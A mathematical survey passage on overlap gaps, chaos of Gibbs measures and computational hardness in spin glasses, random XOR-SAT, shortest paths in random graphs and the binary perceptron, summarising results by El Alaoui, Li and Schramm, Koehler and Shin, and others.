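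In the Ising p-spin model, the first proofs of shattering relied on the overlap gap for pairs. For large p, that gap exists only for values above about 0.589n, which are typical at β above 1.18. *Near-optimal shattering in the Ising pure p-spin* (El Alaoui, 2024) replaces it with a weaker "soft" OGP, which requires that a typical sample from the Gibbs measure has no solution of equal or higher value at certain intermediate distances. Exceptional solutions may still have such neighbours.

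A count shows why this holds at much lower values. For β below β_c, a typical value is βn/2. An instance together with one of its samples x behaves, up to factors that are not exponential in n, like an instance built around x. Its objective at a configuration with overlap q is (βn/2)·q^p plus an ordinary random objective. To match the value of x, the random part has to supply the missing (βn/2)(1 − q^p). If the configuration differs from x in δn spins, then q = 1 − 2δ, and the expected number of matching configurations is at most about

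exp[n·(h(δ) − (β²/4)·(1 − (1 − 2δ)^p)²)],

where h is the entropy function with natural logarithms. For p = 100 and β = 1, the exponent is negative for δ between about 0.1% and 6.8%. A typical sample, with value 0.5n, therefore has no equally good configuration at those distances. Counting all pairs excludes none of these distances at this level, because that count also includes a factor for choosing the first configuration, and exceptional configurations can contribute.

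A finer comparison lowers the required β to about 2√(log p/p) for large p, which matches the predicted β_d to leading order. El Alaoui deduces that the measure shatters at every fixed β between this value and β_c ≈ 1.67. The soft gap also holds between a sample from one instance and the good solutions of a correlated instance.

The same property restricts search algorithms. Suppose a Lipschitz algorithm, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in the couplings, usually finds solutions with at least the value typical at β. As the instance changes gradually, the algorithm's outputs reach intermediate distances from the first one, so the first output can hardly ever be a typical solution. El Alaoui proves that, except in exponentially rare cases, the algorithm's successful outputs lie in a set that has exponentially small probability under the Gibbs measure. Search and sampling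 therefore have different limits. Zhou and colleagues computed both predicted limits for several values of p from 3 to 20, and in every case stable search algorithms reach solutions that are typical at inverse temperatures above β_d.

### From an overlap gap to a jump of the Gibbs measure

The following derivation connects the overlap gap, which concerns pairs of solutions, to continuity, which concerns distributions. It is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem of El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, who prove chaos by other methods.

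Take a path of T + 1 instances from A to an independent copy A′,

A_t = cos(πt/2T)·A + sin(πt/2T)·A′, for t = 0, 1, …, T,

and let μ_t be the Gibbs measure of A_t. Suppose that μ changes in a Lipschitz way, so that W(μ_{t−1}, μ_t) ≤ C/T for every t, where C does not depend on n or T. Suppose also that an ensemble OGP holds along the path: no solution of A₀ and solution of A_t, both above level v, have a normalised distance ‖x − y‖/√n between a and a + g. Finally, suppose that solutions of A₀ and A_T above level v are always at least a + g apart, and that every μ_t puts almost all its weight above v.

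1. Draw X₀ from μ₀. Then use the best coupling of μ₀ and μ₁ to draw X₁ given X₀, the best coupling of μ₁ and μ₂ to draw X₂ given X₁, and so on. In the resulting chain, each X_t has distribution μ_t.
2. The mean squared length of a step is at most C²/T². By Markov's inequality, a given step is as long as g with probability at most C²/(T²g²).
3. Adding up all T steps, the chain contains such a jump with probability at most C²/(T·g²).
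4. Fix T large enough to make this less than 1/2. For large n, the probability that some X_t lies below v is also small, since T does not grow with n.

So with positive probability, the chain stays above v and every step is shorter than g. Its distance from X₀ starts at zero and ends at a + g or more, so the distance would have to enter the forbidden interval. This is impossible, so the Gibbs measure cannot be Lipschitz in the instance.

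In the 4-spin Ising model, two configurations with values above 0.82n never have an overlap between 0.35 and 0.58, so their distance is never between 0.92 and 1.14, and g is about 0.22. For independent instances, all such pairs have an overlap below 0.29, so the ends of the path are far enough apart. At β = 200 the Gibbs measure concentrates above 0.82n, since its average value is within (log 2)n/β of the optimum. For C = 10, a path of 4,000 steps gives a jump probability of at most 1/2. However large the constant C is, the measure sometimes moves faster than C allows.

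The model has an overlap gap near its optimum at every temperature, because the definition of the OGP does not involve β. At high temperature, however, the Gibbs measure is continuous and concentrates far below the level where the gap occurs.

The Lipschitz condition is also stronger than continuity. A measure can cross a gap gradually, a little probability at a time. If each of 100 steps moves 1% of the probability over a distance of 1, every step has transport distance √0.01 = 0.1. With T steps the distance per step is 1/√T, which tends to zero but exceeds the Lipschitz bound C/T for every fixed C once T is large. The derivation excludes continuous change only if the distance per step shrinks faster than 1/√T. It also depends on using the root mean square distance, because the plain average distance for the same transfer is only 1/T per step, which would satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

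The argument needs only the soft OGP, not the full ensemble OGP, because the chain compares later samples only with X₀, a typical solution of the first instance. In the Ising p-spin model with large p, the soft OGP excludes Lipschitz change from about β = 2√(log p/p). Shattering already implies transport disorder chaos in that range, which is a stronger conclusion.

### Chaos without an overlap gap

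The converse fails, because the Gibbs measure can be discontinuous in the instance without an overlap gap, even when typical overlaps fill a whole interval. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, Chen's result rules out an overlap gap at every fixed level below the optimum, and the overlaps of Gibbs samples have no gap at any β above 1. Yet the Gibbs measure is chaotic at every such β.

The reason is that a stable algorithm can find good solutions by using exceptional pairs, whereas a sampler has to reproduce typical solutions. Montanari's algorithm, run to a fixed accuracy on two slightly different instances, produces two near-optimal configurations that are close together, so no overlap gap can exclude such pairs. Independent samples from the two Gibbs measures, however, are almost orthogonal.

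When p is large and β is between 2√(log p/p) and 1.18, the Gibbs measure of the Ising p-spin model shatters, even though pairs of solutions at the values typical of that measure have no overlap gap. Some pattern of more than two solutions may still be impossible in this range.

Ma and Schramm (2025), in *Polynomial-time sampling despite disorder chaos*, describe transport disorder chaos as qualitatively similar to the OGP but technically weaker. The two properties are not equivalent in general, and the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is a counterexample.

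### Changing only the temperature

The derivation above does not extend to continuity in temperature. Changing β while the couplings stay fixed changes the weights of the solutions, but not the solutions themselves or their values. The samples at the two ends of a path of temperatures need not be far apart, so a chain of samples between them may never have to cross a gap.

At high temperature, the sampler's output depends smoothly on both β and the couplings, so El Alaoui and colleagues show that the Gibbs measure changes continuously with both over the same temperature range. Their theorem about chaos at low temperature covers only changes to the couplings.

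In pure spherical models, the Gibbs measure can change continuously with temperature but not with the couplings. Subag proved in 2017 that the measure concentrates on thin bands around the highest peaks of the objective at sufficiently low temperature. A small change of temperature leaves these peaks where they are, and he found no chaos in temperature. But a change of order 1/n in the couplings, in the sense of ε above, is enough to redistribute the probability among the peaks.

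Averages over the whole system are a poor guide to either property. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the average value of H per spin is

(β/2)·(1 − E[q²]),

where q is the overlap of two samples. This average is a continuous function of β at every temperature, including the critical one. It also takes almost the same value on nearly every instance. At β above 1 it therefore hardly changes when the couplings change, although the measure behind it moves by a fixed distance.

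### Chaotic measures that are easy to sample

Transport disorder chaos rules out stable samplers, but an efficient sampler need not be stable. Zhou and colleagues study a sparse model in which each constraint requires the product of k randomly chosen spins to equal a random sign. With n spins, each appearing in D constraints on average, there are nD/k constraints. For large k, they prove that the Gibbs measure shatters for β between about √(2 log k/D) and √(k/(2D)). In this range every stable sampler fails, and Glauber dynamics takes exponential time to reach the Gibbs measure.

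A method based on linear algebra still samples from part of the range. With t = tanh β, the weight of a constraint is proportional to 1 + t if it holds and 1 − t if it does not. Both cases equal

(1 − t) · 1 + t · (2 if the constraint holds, 0 otherwise).

One can therefore keep each constraint with probability t, ignore the rest, and draw a uniformly random solution of those that remain. The constraints are linear equations when written with bits instead of signs, so Gaussian elimination can be used to draw such a solution. If the r constraints kept are independent, they have 2^(n−r) solutions with weight 2^r each. Their total weight is therefore 2ⁿ whichever constraints are kept, so no choice needs extra weight and the procedure samples correctly.

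The constraints are likely to be independent as long as their number, about t·nD/k, is at least slightly below n. For D = 3k this means t < 1/3, or β below about 0.347. At k = 100, shattering starts at β = 0.175 according to the leading-order formulas, so the method reaches well into the shattered range. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm Eugene Prange published in 1962. They also show that a quantum algorithm reaches the same temperatures, so the quantum algorithm has no advantage here over the classical method.

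This example depends on the special structure of linear equations, and an earlier one, for short paths in a random graph, relied on listing nearly all the solutions. Ma and Schramm found an example that needs neither. They sample uniformly from all independent sets of G(n, 1/2). This is the hardcore model, which gives each independent set S the weight λ^|S|, at fugacity λ = 1. By the count for cliques, there are about 2^((α − α²/2)(log₂ n)²) independent sets of size α log₂ n. This number is largest at α = 1, so a typical independent set has about log₂ n vertices, half the maximum. The greedy algorithm also stops at this size, and the counting arguments for overlap gaps no longer exclude anything there.

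The measure is nevertheless chaotic. Since the sets are so small, Ma and Schramm divide distances by the typical size of a set instead of n, so two disjoint sets of typical size have squared distance 2. Let S be an independent set with m vertices, and redraw each pair of vertices with probability s. Each pair inside S then has an edge with probability s/2. An independent set of the new graph can share with S at most about

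2 log₂ m / log₂(1/(1 − s/2))

vertices, which is a vanishing fraction of m as m grows. For any fixed s > 0, the squared transport distance between the two measures therefore tends to 2, the value for disjoint sets. The limit is remote, however. At s = 0.1 the bound is smaller than m only when m exceeds about 209, which requires a graph with more than 2²⁰⁹ vertices.

Glauber dynamics samples from this measure in O(n) steps. It starts from the empty set and picks a random vertex at each step. If the vertex has no neighbour in the set, a coin flip decides whether to add it or, if it is already in the set, whether to remove it. Removals are rare because the set contains so few of the n vertices, so the run closely follows a greedy algorithm that takes the vertices in random order. Ma and Schramm stop the run at k = log₂ n − 30 log₂ log₂ n vertices. Up to this size, nearly every independent set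 can grow in almost the same number of ways, so the resulting set is almost uniformly distributed among the independent sets of size k. It can be coupled with a uniformly random independent set of typical size so that the two share all but a vanishing fraction of their vertices, and the transport distance tends to zero.

The theorem is asymptotic, because k is positive only for n above about 2²³⁷. It also guarantees closeness in transport distance, not in total variation. Still, it shows that a standard algorithm can sample from a standard model despite chaos.

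In discussing spin glasses, Ma and Schramm note that the proofs of stability for gradient methods and stochastic localization cover only a fixed number of steps, while a polynomial-time algorithm may take a number of steps that grows with n. They doubt that longer runs of stochastic localization would sample p-spin models in the hard range, but chaos does not rule this out. They know of no proof that even Glauber dynamics is slow for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature.

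## Easy problems that have an overlap gap

Efficient samplers exist for some chaotic Gibbs measures, such as the hardcore model on G(n, 1/2). Similarly, fast algorithms exactly solve a few random search problems even though they have an overlap gap.

### Linear equations modulo 2

In random XOR-SAT, n bits have to satisfy m equations. Each equation picks k of the bits at random and requires their sum to be even or odd, depending on a coin flip. Two solutions x and y must therefore differ in an even number of the bits in every equation. If they differ in a fraction δ of all n bits, a given equation permits this with probability (1 + (1 − 2δ)^k)/2. The expected number of ways to choose the differing bits is about

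exp[n · (h(δ) + (m/n) · log((1 + (1 − 2δ)^k)/2))],

where h is the entropy function with natural logarithms. For k = 5 and m = 0.9n, the exponent is negative for δ between 4% and 30%, so no two solutions differ in such a fraction of the bits. Distant pairs do exist, because the system has at least 2^(0.1n) solutions, far more than lie within 4% of any one of them.

Gaussian elimination solves the system in about n³ steps. It uses one equation to express a bit through the others, substitutes the result into the remaining equations, and repeats. A small system illustrates how sensitive the answer can be:

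x₁ = b₁, x₁ + x₂ = b₂, x₂ + x₃ = b₃, x₃ + x₄ = b₄,

with all sums taken modulo 2. Elimination gives x₁ = b₁, x₂ = b₁ + b₂, x₃ = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ and x₄ = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄. If every right-hand side is 0, the solution is 0000. Changing b₁ to 1 turns it into 1111.

This system has only one solution, so every correct method makes the same jump. A large random system has many solutions, but its gap also forces a jump. Suppose we replace the right-hand sides one at a time with new coin flips. The count above also rules out distances between 4% and 30% from any solution of the first system to any solution of a later one. Once all the right-hand sides are new, every solution is more than 30% away from every solution of the first system. At some step, elimination must therefore change at least 26% of the bits when a single right-hand side is replaced. It can do this because it is not stable, whereas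 a stable algorithm cannot.

### Exact methods and noise

Lattice methods can also solve problems that the usual evidence suggests are hard. Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna gave an example in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2022). The data are d + 1 random points y_i in d-dimensional space. Each point's coordinate x_i along one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, and the task is to recover these signs.

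Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation Σ λ_i y_i = 0, whose coefficients λ_i are easy to compute. Along the hidden direction, this relation becomes Σ λ_i x_i = 0, so the task is number partitioning with a perfect partition hidden in the list. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm finds a lattice vector at most about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. With enough digits of each λ_i, every wrong choice of signs corresponds to a lattice vector longer than this bound, so the algorithm returns the hidden signs. Earlier lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and for a family of convex relaxations, rather than an OGP, had suggested that no fast algorithm could succeed with so few points.

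Both methods rely on exact algebra and fail when the data is slightly noisy. The lattice method tolerates only exponentially small errors. Elimination fails when there are more equations than bits and 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, because it adds equations together, and the sum of 100 equations is wrong with probability 43%. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) therefore treats problems with a linear structure as exceptions to the conjectured link between disconnected solutions and hardness. According to *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024), most researchers dismissed XOR-SAT for this reason and came to accept an OGP as plausible evidence that a problem is hard for algorithms in general.

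### Shortest paths in a random graph

Li and Schramm then found an exception without this algebraic structure: finding a shortest path between two given vertices, s and t, in G(n, q). They set q = C log n/n for a constant C > 1, which makes the graph just dense enough to be connected. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path in time proportional to the number of edges, by visiting the neighbours of s, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches t.

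About (nq)^ℓ vertices lie ℓ steps from s, so the search reaches most of the graph after about

ℓ* = log n/log(nq)

steps. For a billion vertices and C = 2, the average degree is about 41 and ℓ* is about 5.6. With high probability the shortest path has length close to ℓ*, and about n^ε paths have length at most (1 + ε)ℓ*.

Two different near-shortest paths share almost no edges. Most pairs of vertices are about ℓ* steps apart. If a path leaves a shortest path at one vertex and rejoins it at another, the detour is typically about that long too, however close together the two vertices are on the shortest path. A path that shares half the edges of the shortest path is therefore about 1.5ℓ* steps long, which is not near-shortest.

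A count makes this precise. The expected number of pairs of different near-shortest paths that share k edges is at most about

2(k + 1) · n^(2ε)/(nq)^k.

Since (nq)^ℓ* = n, this is small once k is somewhat above 2εℓ*. For ε = 0.05, two near-shortest paths in a very large graph are either identical or share at most about 10% of their edges. Nearly disjoint pairs exist because if we split the vertices other than the endpoints into two halves, we can find a near-shortest path through each half.

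The gap also holds between near-shortest paths in a graph and those in a partly resampled copy, since any edge they share must be present in both graphs. When resampling removes an edge of the current path, the next near-shortest path is almost disjoint from it. Li and Schramm deduce that stable algorithms must sometimes fail. If an algorithm's outputs on two graphs with correlation 0.9 always share more edges than the gap permits for different paths, it must fail on more than 1.7% of graphs.

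The objection about noise does not apply to shortest paths, because if every edge length is wrong by up to 1%, the path found is still within about 2% of the shortest. Li and Schramm prove that the gap also occurs in the complete graph with independent, exponentially distributed edge lengths, so sparsity is not the cause. Dhawan and colleagues point out that linear programming, a general method of optimisation, also solves the problem.

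### How low-degree polynomials get past the gap

Low-degree polynomials can also locate the short paths. Let A_ab be 1 if an edge joins a and b, and 0 otherwise, and let m be the whole number one above ℓ* rounded up. For each pair of vertices i and j, define

f_ij = Σ_P Π_{ab in P} A_ab,

where P runs over all possible paths with m edges from s to t that use the edge ij. The product is 1 if the whole path is present, so f_ij counts the paths of this length through ij. Its degree is m, which is of order log n/log log n. Li and Schramm prove that the correlation between f_ij and the indicator that ij lies on such a path tends to 1.

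The usual argument against polynomials works only if the polynomial is stable and succeeds, and the gap holds, along a chain of T + 1 graphs. For polynomials of degree D, the stability bound requires T to be larger than about 3D(6e)^D, which is about 17 million for D = 5. The failure probabilities on these graphs add up, so the theorem only excludes polynomials that fail with probability below 2^(−O(D)). It does not cover a polynomial that fails on 1% of graphs, except at very small degrees.

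The bound on the probability that the gap fails is also too weak for a long chain. Li and Schramm's bound is of order log log n/log n. With a polynomial of degree m, each step must resample much less than a fraction 1/m of the pairs, because otherwise a typical path loses an edge. The chain then has many more than log n/log log n steps, and the failure bounds add up to more than 1, so the argument does not rule out any polynomial of this degree.

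The form of the output also matters. The polynomials mark the edges of all the m-edge paths, of which there are typically between nq and (nq)². As the graph changes, these paths disappear and new ones appear a few at a time, so the marked set can change gradually even though no single path can. The jump occurs in the further step of choosing one of the marked paths. Li and Schramm acknowledge that marking all the paths does not strictly meet the definition in their lower bound, which requires an output close to one path. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* nevertheless concludes that shortest paths are not a counterexample to the low-degree framework, because polynomials of degree O(log n) succeed, but that they are evidence that the OGP may be unreliable when used alone.

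Sampling is easy because at most about n^(1+ε) walks of length (1 + ε)ℓ* start at s. A computer can list them all, keep the paths that end at t, and pick one at random. The uniform measure on near-shortest paths still has transport disorder chaos, because after resampling a fixed fraction 1 − ρ of the pairs, a path of ℓ* edges survives with probability about ρ^ℓ*, which tends to zero as n grows. But for ρ = 0.9 and C = 2, more than half of the paths survive when n is a billion, and the share falls to 10% only at about 10⁵² vertices.

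### Searching over trees instead of paths

The gap disappears if one looks for a tree. Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, compare two formulations. One minimises the length of a path from s to t. The other minimises

Σ_v d_T(s, v)

over all spanning trees T, where d_T(s, v) is the number of steps from s to v within the tree. The best tree contains a shortest path from s to every vertex, including t.

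Local search solves the second problem on every connected graph. If T is not optimal, some vertex v has a neighbour u with d_T(s, u) + 1 < d_T(s, v). Attaching v to u instead of its current parent shortens the routes to v and to every vertex below it in the tree. The total is a whole number below n², so local search needs fewer than n² moves. There are no comparable moves for a path, because every other path of similar length is almost disjoint from it.

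Koehler and Shin prove that the tree formulation has no ensemble OGP. Suppose nearly all vertices are d steps from s, and two graphs have correlation ρ close to 1. When their random shortest-path trees are paired as closely as possible, the trees share about a fraction ρ^d of their edges. Roughly speaking, a vertex's possible parent in one graph is still a possible parent in the other only if all d edges on the route from s survive. Adjusting ρ can give any overlap between 0 and 1. In simulations with 100,000 vertices, the overlap of the trees fell smoothly, while the overlap of the paths to one fixed vertex dropped abruptly. Changing a single edge of the tree can replace most of the path to t.

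The trees nevertheless have transport disorder chaos. For any fixed ρ below 1, the overlap under the best pairing is at most about 4/27, or 15%, in the limit of large n. Intermediate overlaps occur when 1 − ρ is of order 1/d, which tends to zero. As in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the measure is chaotic but has no overlap gap. Sampling is still easy. After a breadth-first search, one picks each vertex's parent at random from its neighbours one step closer to s.

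### The Franz–Parisi potential

Physicists use the Franz–Parisi potential to test whether local search can move away from a typical solution. First, draw a solution x₀ from the Gibbs measure at inverse temperature β. For each overlap r, let Z(r) be the total Gibbs weight, before normalisation, of the solutions whose overlap with x₀ is close to r. The potential is

F(r) = −(1/(βN)) · log Z(r),

where N is a scale such as the number of spins. A low value of F(r) means that solutions at overlap r carry a lot of weight. If F rises and then falls again as r decreases from 1, there is a free-energy barrier. A Markov chain that starts at x₀ and makes small moves must cross overlaps with very little weight, so it stays near x₀ for a long time.

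Koehler and Shin give each path P the weight (log n)^(−β|P|), where |P| is its length. When β is above 1, almost every sample is an exact shortest path. They prove that F is higher at every overlap between 0.01 and 0.99 than at overlap 1, by at least a constant times β − 1. The long detours that cause the overlap gap also cause this barrier. For trees, they find no barrier in any regime.

The potential and the OGP therefore both imply that local search should fail in the path formulation and succeed in the tree formulation. By contrast, the low-degree method predicts that shortest paths are easy to find. The potential requires only one graph, whereas an ensemble OGP compares several, but neither is enough to establish whether a problem is hard. Koehler and Shin also mention that barriers can trap a Markov chain at positive temperature even when the objective has a single peak.

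Their comparison has a parallel in ordinary optimisation. They define a function of four variables, each +1 or −1, whose maximum is 5, and extend it to the inside of the cube in two ways that agree at the corners. On one extension, gradient ascent from the centre ends at a corner where the value is 3. The other extension is concave, so gradient ascent finds the maximum.

### A jump in temperature without an overlap gap

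For spanning trees, Koehler and Shin use the Gibbs weight

exp[−β · log log n · Σ_v d_T(s, v)].

At β = 0 all spanning trees are equally likely, and as β tends to infinity only shortest-path trees remain. In a large graph, almost every vertex is d or d + 1 steps from s, where d is a whole number next to ℓ*. Let Δ be the limit of d − ℓ*, which lies between 0 and 1.

A rough calculation puts the transition at β = 1 − Δ. A vertex at distance d has about (log n)^Δ possible parents on the level above. It usually has about log n possible parents on its own level, but using one makes its route one step longer, which multiplies the weight by (log n)^(−β). The extra choices outweigh this factor when β is below 1 − Δ. The same comparison applies to nearly all vertices at distance d, so they tend to switch together.

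Koehler and Shin quantify the change with a transport distance equal to the average fraction of vertices whose parent differs. Above the critical value β_c, which is usually 1 − Δ, the distance from the Gibbs measure to the uniform measure on shortest-path trees tends to zero. Below β_c, it stays positive. In most regimes with a transition, the Gibbs measure jumps, meaning that some values of β arbitrarily close to β_c give measures a fixed distance from the one at β_c. The transition is continuous only in a borderline case, where a fraction of order 1/log log n of the vertices are at distance d. The transport distance between the measures at β and β_c is then at most of order √|β − β_c|.

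The tree model therefore has no overlap gap and no free-energy barrier, but its Gibbs measure can jump with temperature and is chaotic in the instance at low temperature. The absence of an OGP therefore does not imply that the Gibbs measure is continuous in temperature or in the instance. The jump can also be invisible in the leading term of the free energy. In one regime this term is −1/β, which is smooth at β_c, although the measure changes abruptly there.

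### When a gap counts as evidence

Li and Schramm asked when an OGP is good evidence of hardness. Huang and Sellke answered with the rule that a search may take time p^(−c) for some constant c > 0, where p is the probability that the gap fails. They tentatively suggested treating an OGP as evidence of hardness only if p shrinks faster than every power of 1/n.

This condition follows from the stronger proof for low-degree polynomials, which can rule out polynomials with any constant success probability if their degree is well below log(1/p). By the usual rule of thumb, degree D corresponds to a running time of about e^D, so the degrees ruled out go beyond polynomial time only if log(1/p) grows faster than log n.

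*Spin glasses, algorithms, and inference* (Huang, 2025) applies this to shortest paths. With p of order log log n/log n, the argument reaches only degree log log n, which corresponds to a running time of about log n, less than it takes to read the graph. A sharper analysis could not make p much smaller than log n/n, because an edge joins s and t directly with about that probability, and the gap then disappears. Even with that improvement, the predicted running time would still be at most polynomial.

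The table tests the rule on several problems. The constant c > 0 may differ from entry to entry.

| Problem | Bound on p | Time suggested by the rule | Time of known algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cliques in G(n, 1/2) | n^(−c log n) | n^(c log n) | n^(c log n) |
| Random k-SAT, long clauses | 2^(−cn) | 2^(cn) | 2^(o(n)) |
| Random XOR-SAT | 2^(−cn) | 2^(cn) | n³ |
| Shortest path, sparse graph | log log n/log n | a power of log n | about n log n |
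| Shortest path, random edge lengths | a power of 1/n | a power of n | n² |

The weaker criterion classifies shortest paths correctly. It also classifies cliques and long satisfiability formulas as hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for either in the relevant range. XOR-SAT is a counterexample to both versions of the criterion, and the satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 contradict the exact predicted running time, p^(−c).

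Excluding problems with algebraic structure is only a partial remedy, because that structure may be hard to recognise in advance. One of the new satisfiability algorithms also relies on algebra, even though a general formula is not a system of linear equations.

Another limitation is that an OGP describes a gap in only one formulation's space of solutions. For shortest paths, searching over trees instead of paths removes the gap. An OGP for cliques or satisfying assignments does not rule out a similar reformulation. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) therefore distinguishes the general claim that an OGP implies hardness, which shortest paths disprove, from the limits on particular classes of algorithms, which remain valid.

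Li and Schramm mention other features that might explain why shortest paths are easy. There are only polynomially many near-optimal paths, whereas a spin glass has exponentially many near-optimal configurations. A path must also be connected, a constraint that spin configurations do not have. They also question whether stable algorithms are the right class to study, because the good solutions of these problems are sensitive to small changes in the data. They suggest proving limits on unstable methods such as linear programming, and checking the easy problems from a first algorithms course for an overlap gap.

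## A single neuron with binary weights

The simplest training problem with a proven overlap gap uses the binary perceptron, a single neuron with n inputs and n weights x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and gives one of two answers depending on whether the sum reaches a threshold. Training means choosing weights that give the right answer on αn patterns, each a list of n inputs. If the patterns and the right answers are random, there is no rule to discover, so the neuron can only memorise the answers.

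For a pattern a whose inputs g_a1, …, g_an are independent standard normal numbers, let

S_a(x) = (g_a1 x₁ + … + g_an xₙ)/√n.

Reversing the sign of a whole pattern swaps the two answers, so we can assume that the right answer always requires a large sum. A solution of the ordinary binary perceptron satisfies S_a(x) ≥ κ for every pattern, where κ is a fixed margin. The symmetric version requires |S_a(x)| ≤ κ instead. This resembles number partitioning with αn lists, because one choice of signs has to balance every list, though only to within κ√n. In the general notation, R is the table of patterns and H(x, R) is the number of patterns that meet the condition.

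The capacity is the largest α at which solutions exist with high probability. In the symmetric model, a fixed x meets one condition with probability p = P(|Z| ≤ κ), where Z is a standard normal variable. The expected number of solutions is 2ⁿp^(αn), which falls below 1 at

α_c = 1/log₂(1/p).

Perkins and Xu, and independently Abbe, Li and Sly, proved that this is the exact capacity. It is about 1.816 for κ = 1 and close to 1/log₂(1/κ) for small κ.

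The ordinary model with κ = 0 has a capacity of about 0.833. The same count gives 1, because each pattern rules out half of all weight vectors on average. This is too high because a few instances with very many solutions inflate the average number of solutions. Krauth and Mézard predicted the value 0.833 in 1989 with methods from spin-glass physics. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this large, and Huang proved that it is no larger, both subject to numerical conditions. Jo and Lee (2026) report in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* that Shmalo has since verified these conditions by computer, so the value 0.83308 is now proved.

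### Almost every solution is isolated

In random k-SAT, solutions form clusters only above a certain density, but in the binary perceptron, at every positive α, almost every solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to n. Perkins and Xu proved this for the symmetric model, as did Abbe, Li and Sly. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved it for the ordinary model at every margin, and for many other conditions on S_a(x).

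A count explains the isolation. Let x be a solution with κ = 0, and let y differ from x in δn weights. For small δ, their sums on one pattern differ by about 2√δ, so x satisfies the pattern and y does not with a probability proportional to √δ. Given that x is a solution, y is one too with probability about

exp[−(2α/π)√δ · n].

There are only about exp[h(δ)n] choices for y, where h is the entropy function with natural logarithms. For small δ, h(δ) is close to δ log(1/δ), which is much smaller than √δ. So however small α is, some range of δ contains no other solutions. In a sparse formula, by contrast, each variable appears in only a few clauses, and many variables can change without violating a clause.

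This count does not prove the claim for the ordinary model, where exceptional instances dominate the average. Gong and Li instead bound the fraction of solutions that have a close neighbour. To do this, they average the indicator that x and y are both solutions, divided by the total number of solutions Z. They draw the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution, so that the number of patterns ruling out one set of weight vectors is independent of the number ruling out a different set. If x is a solution, any further pattern can only lower the chance that y is one too, and can only raise 1/Z. The two quantities are therefore negatively correlated, and the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. The resulting bound has half the exponent of the rough count. For α = 0.5 and a million weights, it shows that a typical solution has no other solution within about 300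 weight changes.

A similar estimate applies if y has to solve a slightly different instance, because changing the patterns only makes the sums for x and y differ more. Nearly every solution of the old instance is then far from every solution of the new one. This indicates that the uniform measure on solutions, the Gibbs measure at zero temperature, has transport disorder chaos at every α > 0. It agrees with El Alaoui and Gamarnik's theorem that, in the symmetric model, no stable algorithm can approximately sample from the solutions at any positive density.

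### Algorithms that find solutions anyway

Fast algorithms can find solutions at small positive α, although Huang and Kabashima concluded from their calculations in 2014 that isolation makes the search hard at every positive α. Even a majority vote, which gives each weight the sign of the sum of its inputs over all patterns, comes close to a solution. With κ = 0, the average of S_a(x) is then about √(2/(πα)), with fluctuations of about 1. At α = 0.1 the average is 2.5, so the neuron gets only about 0.6% of the patterns wrong. In 1998 Kim and Roche turned this idea into an algorithm with several stages, in which later groups of weights correct the remaining errors, and proved that it finds a solution for α below 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou later reached α = 0.1 with methods for balancing vectors.

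Jo and Lee more than tripled this with an online algorithm. It fixes each weight after seeing only the inputs for that weight and earlier ones, and it runs in time proportional to the size of the table of patterns. They also found the exact limit of all online algorithms.

As the weights come in, each sum S_a performs a random walk, which for large n looks like Brownian motion over one unit of time. Each choice of sign also pushes the sums in a chosen direction, but the average squared push per pattern cannot exceed 2/(πα). With more patterns, each one gets a smaller share. Let E be the smallest value of this budget with which one can steer a Brownian path so that it always ends above κ. The online limit is then

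α = 2/(πE).

For κ = 0, Jo and Lee prove with computer assistance that E lies between 1.736 and 1.944, so the limit lies between 0.327 and 0.367. No polynomial-time algorithm, online or not, has a proven guarantee at a higher density.

The gap between the capacity and the online limit depends strongly on the margin κ. For large positive κ, the two are nearly equal, at about 2/(πκ²). For large negative κ, the capacity is larger than the online limit by a factor of order κ².

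### Rare solutions with many neighbours

The conjecture that successful algorithms find rare solutions in dense regions dates from 2015. The guarantee for the online algorithm shows that its solutions are of this kind. At any density below the limit, every S_a(x) exceeds κ by at least some fixed ρ > 0. Changing one weight alters each sum by at most about 2√(2 log(αn²))/√n, which tends to zero as n grows. With n = 1,000,000, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, changing any six weights therefore still leaves a solution. Gong and Li's theorem implies that solutions with such close neighbours make up at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the total, for some constant c > 0.

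Abbe, Li and Sly proved that the symmetric model has large clusters of solutions. At low densities, one cluster extends almost across the whole cube, and its solutions are connected by steps that each change a single weight. A version of the Kim–Roche algorithm finds solutions in this cluster.

Such clusters do not rule out algorithms also finding isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* shows that, in the ordinary model at every κ and every α > 0, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If it finds some solution with probability tending to 1, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to 0. The theorem covers the Kim–Roche algorithm and polynomials of degree below order n/log n. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) treats the online case.

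The proof for stable algorithms uses no overlap gap. It changes the patterns very slightly and asks how many solutions the new instance has near an isolated solution of the old one. A stable algorithm that reliably found isolated solutions on both instances would require exactly one. For any two weight vectors near the old solution, however, the sums are positively correlated. By an inequality due to Loren Pitt, a solution in one part of the neighbourhood therefore makes a solution in another part more likely. If there is exactly one solution with probability s, the probability of some other number is at least 2s²/9. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

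s + 2s²/9 ≤ 1,

which gives s ≤ 0.842. The authors leave open whether the success probability of a stable algorithm must in fact tend to zero.

### Where the multi-OGP begins

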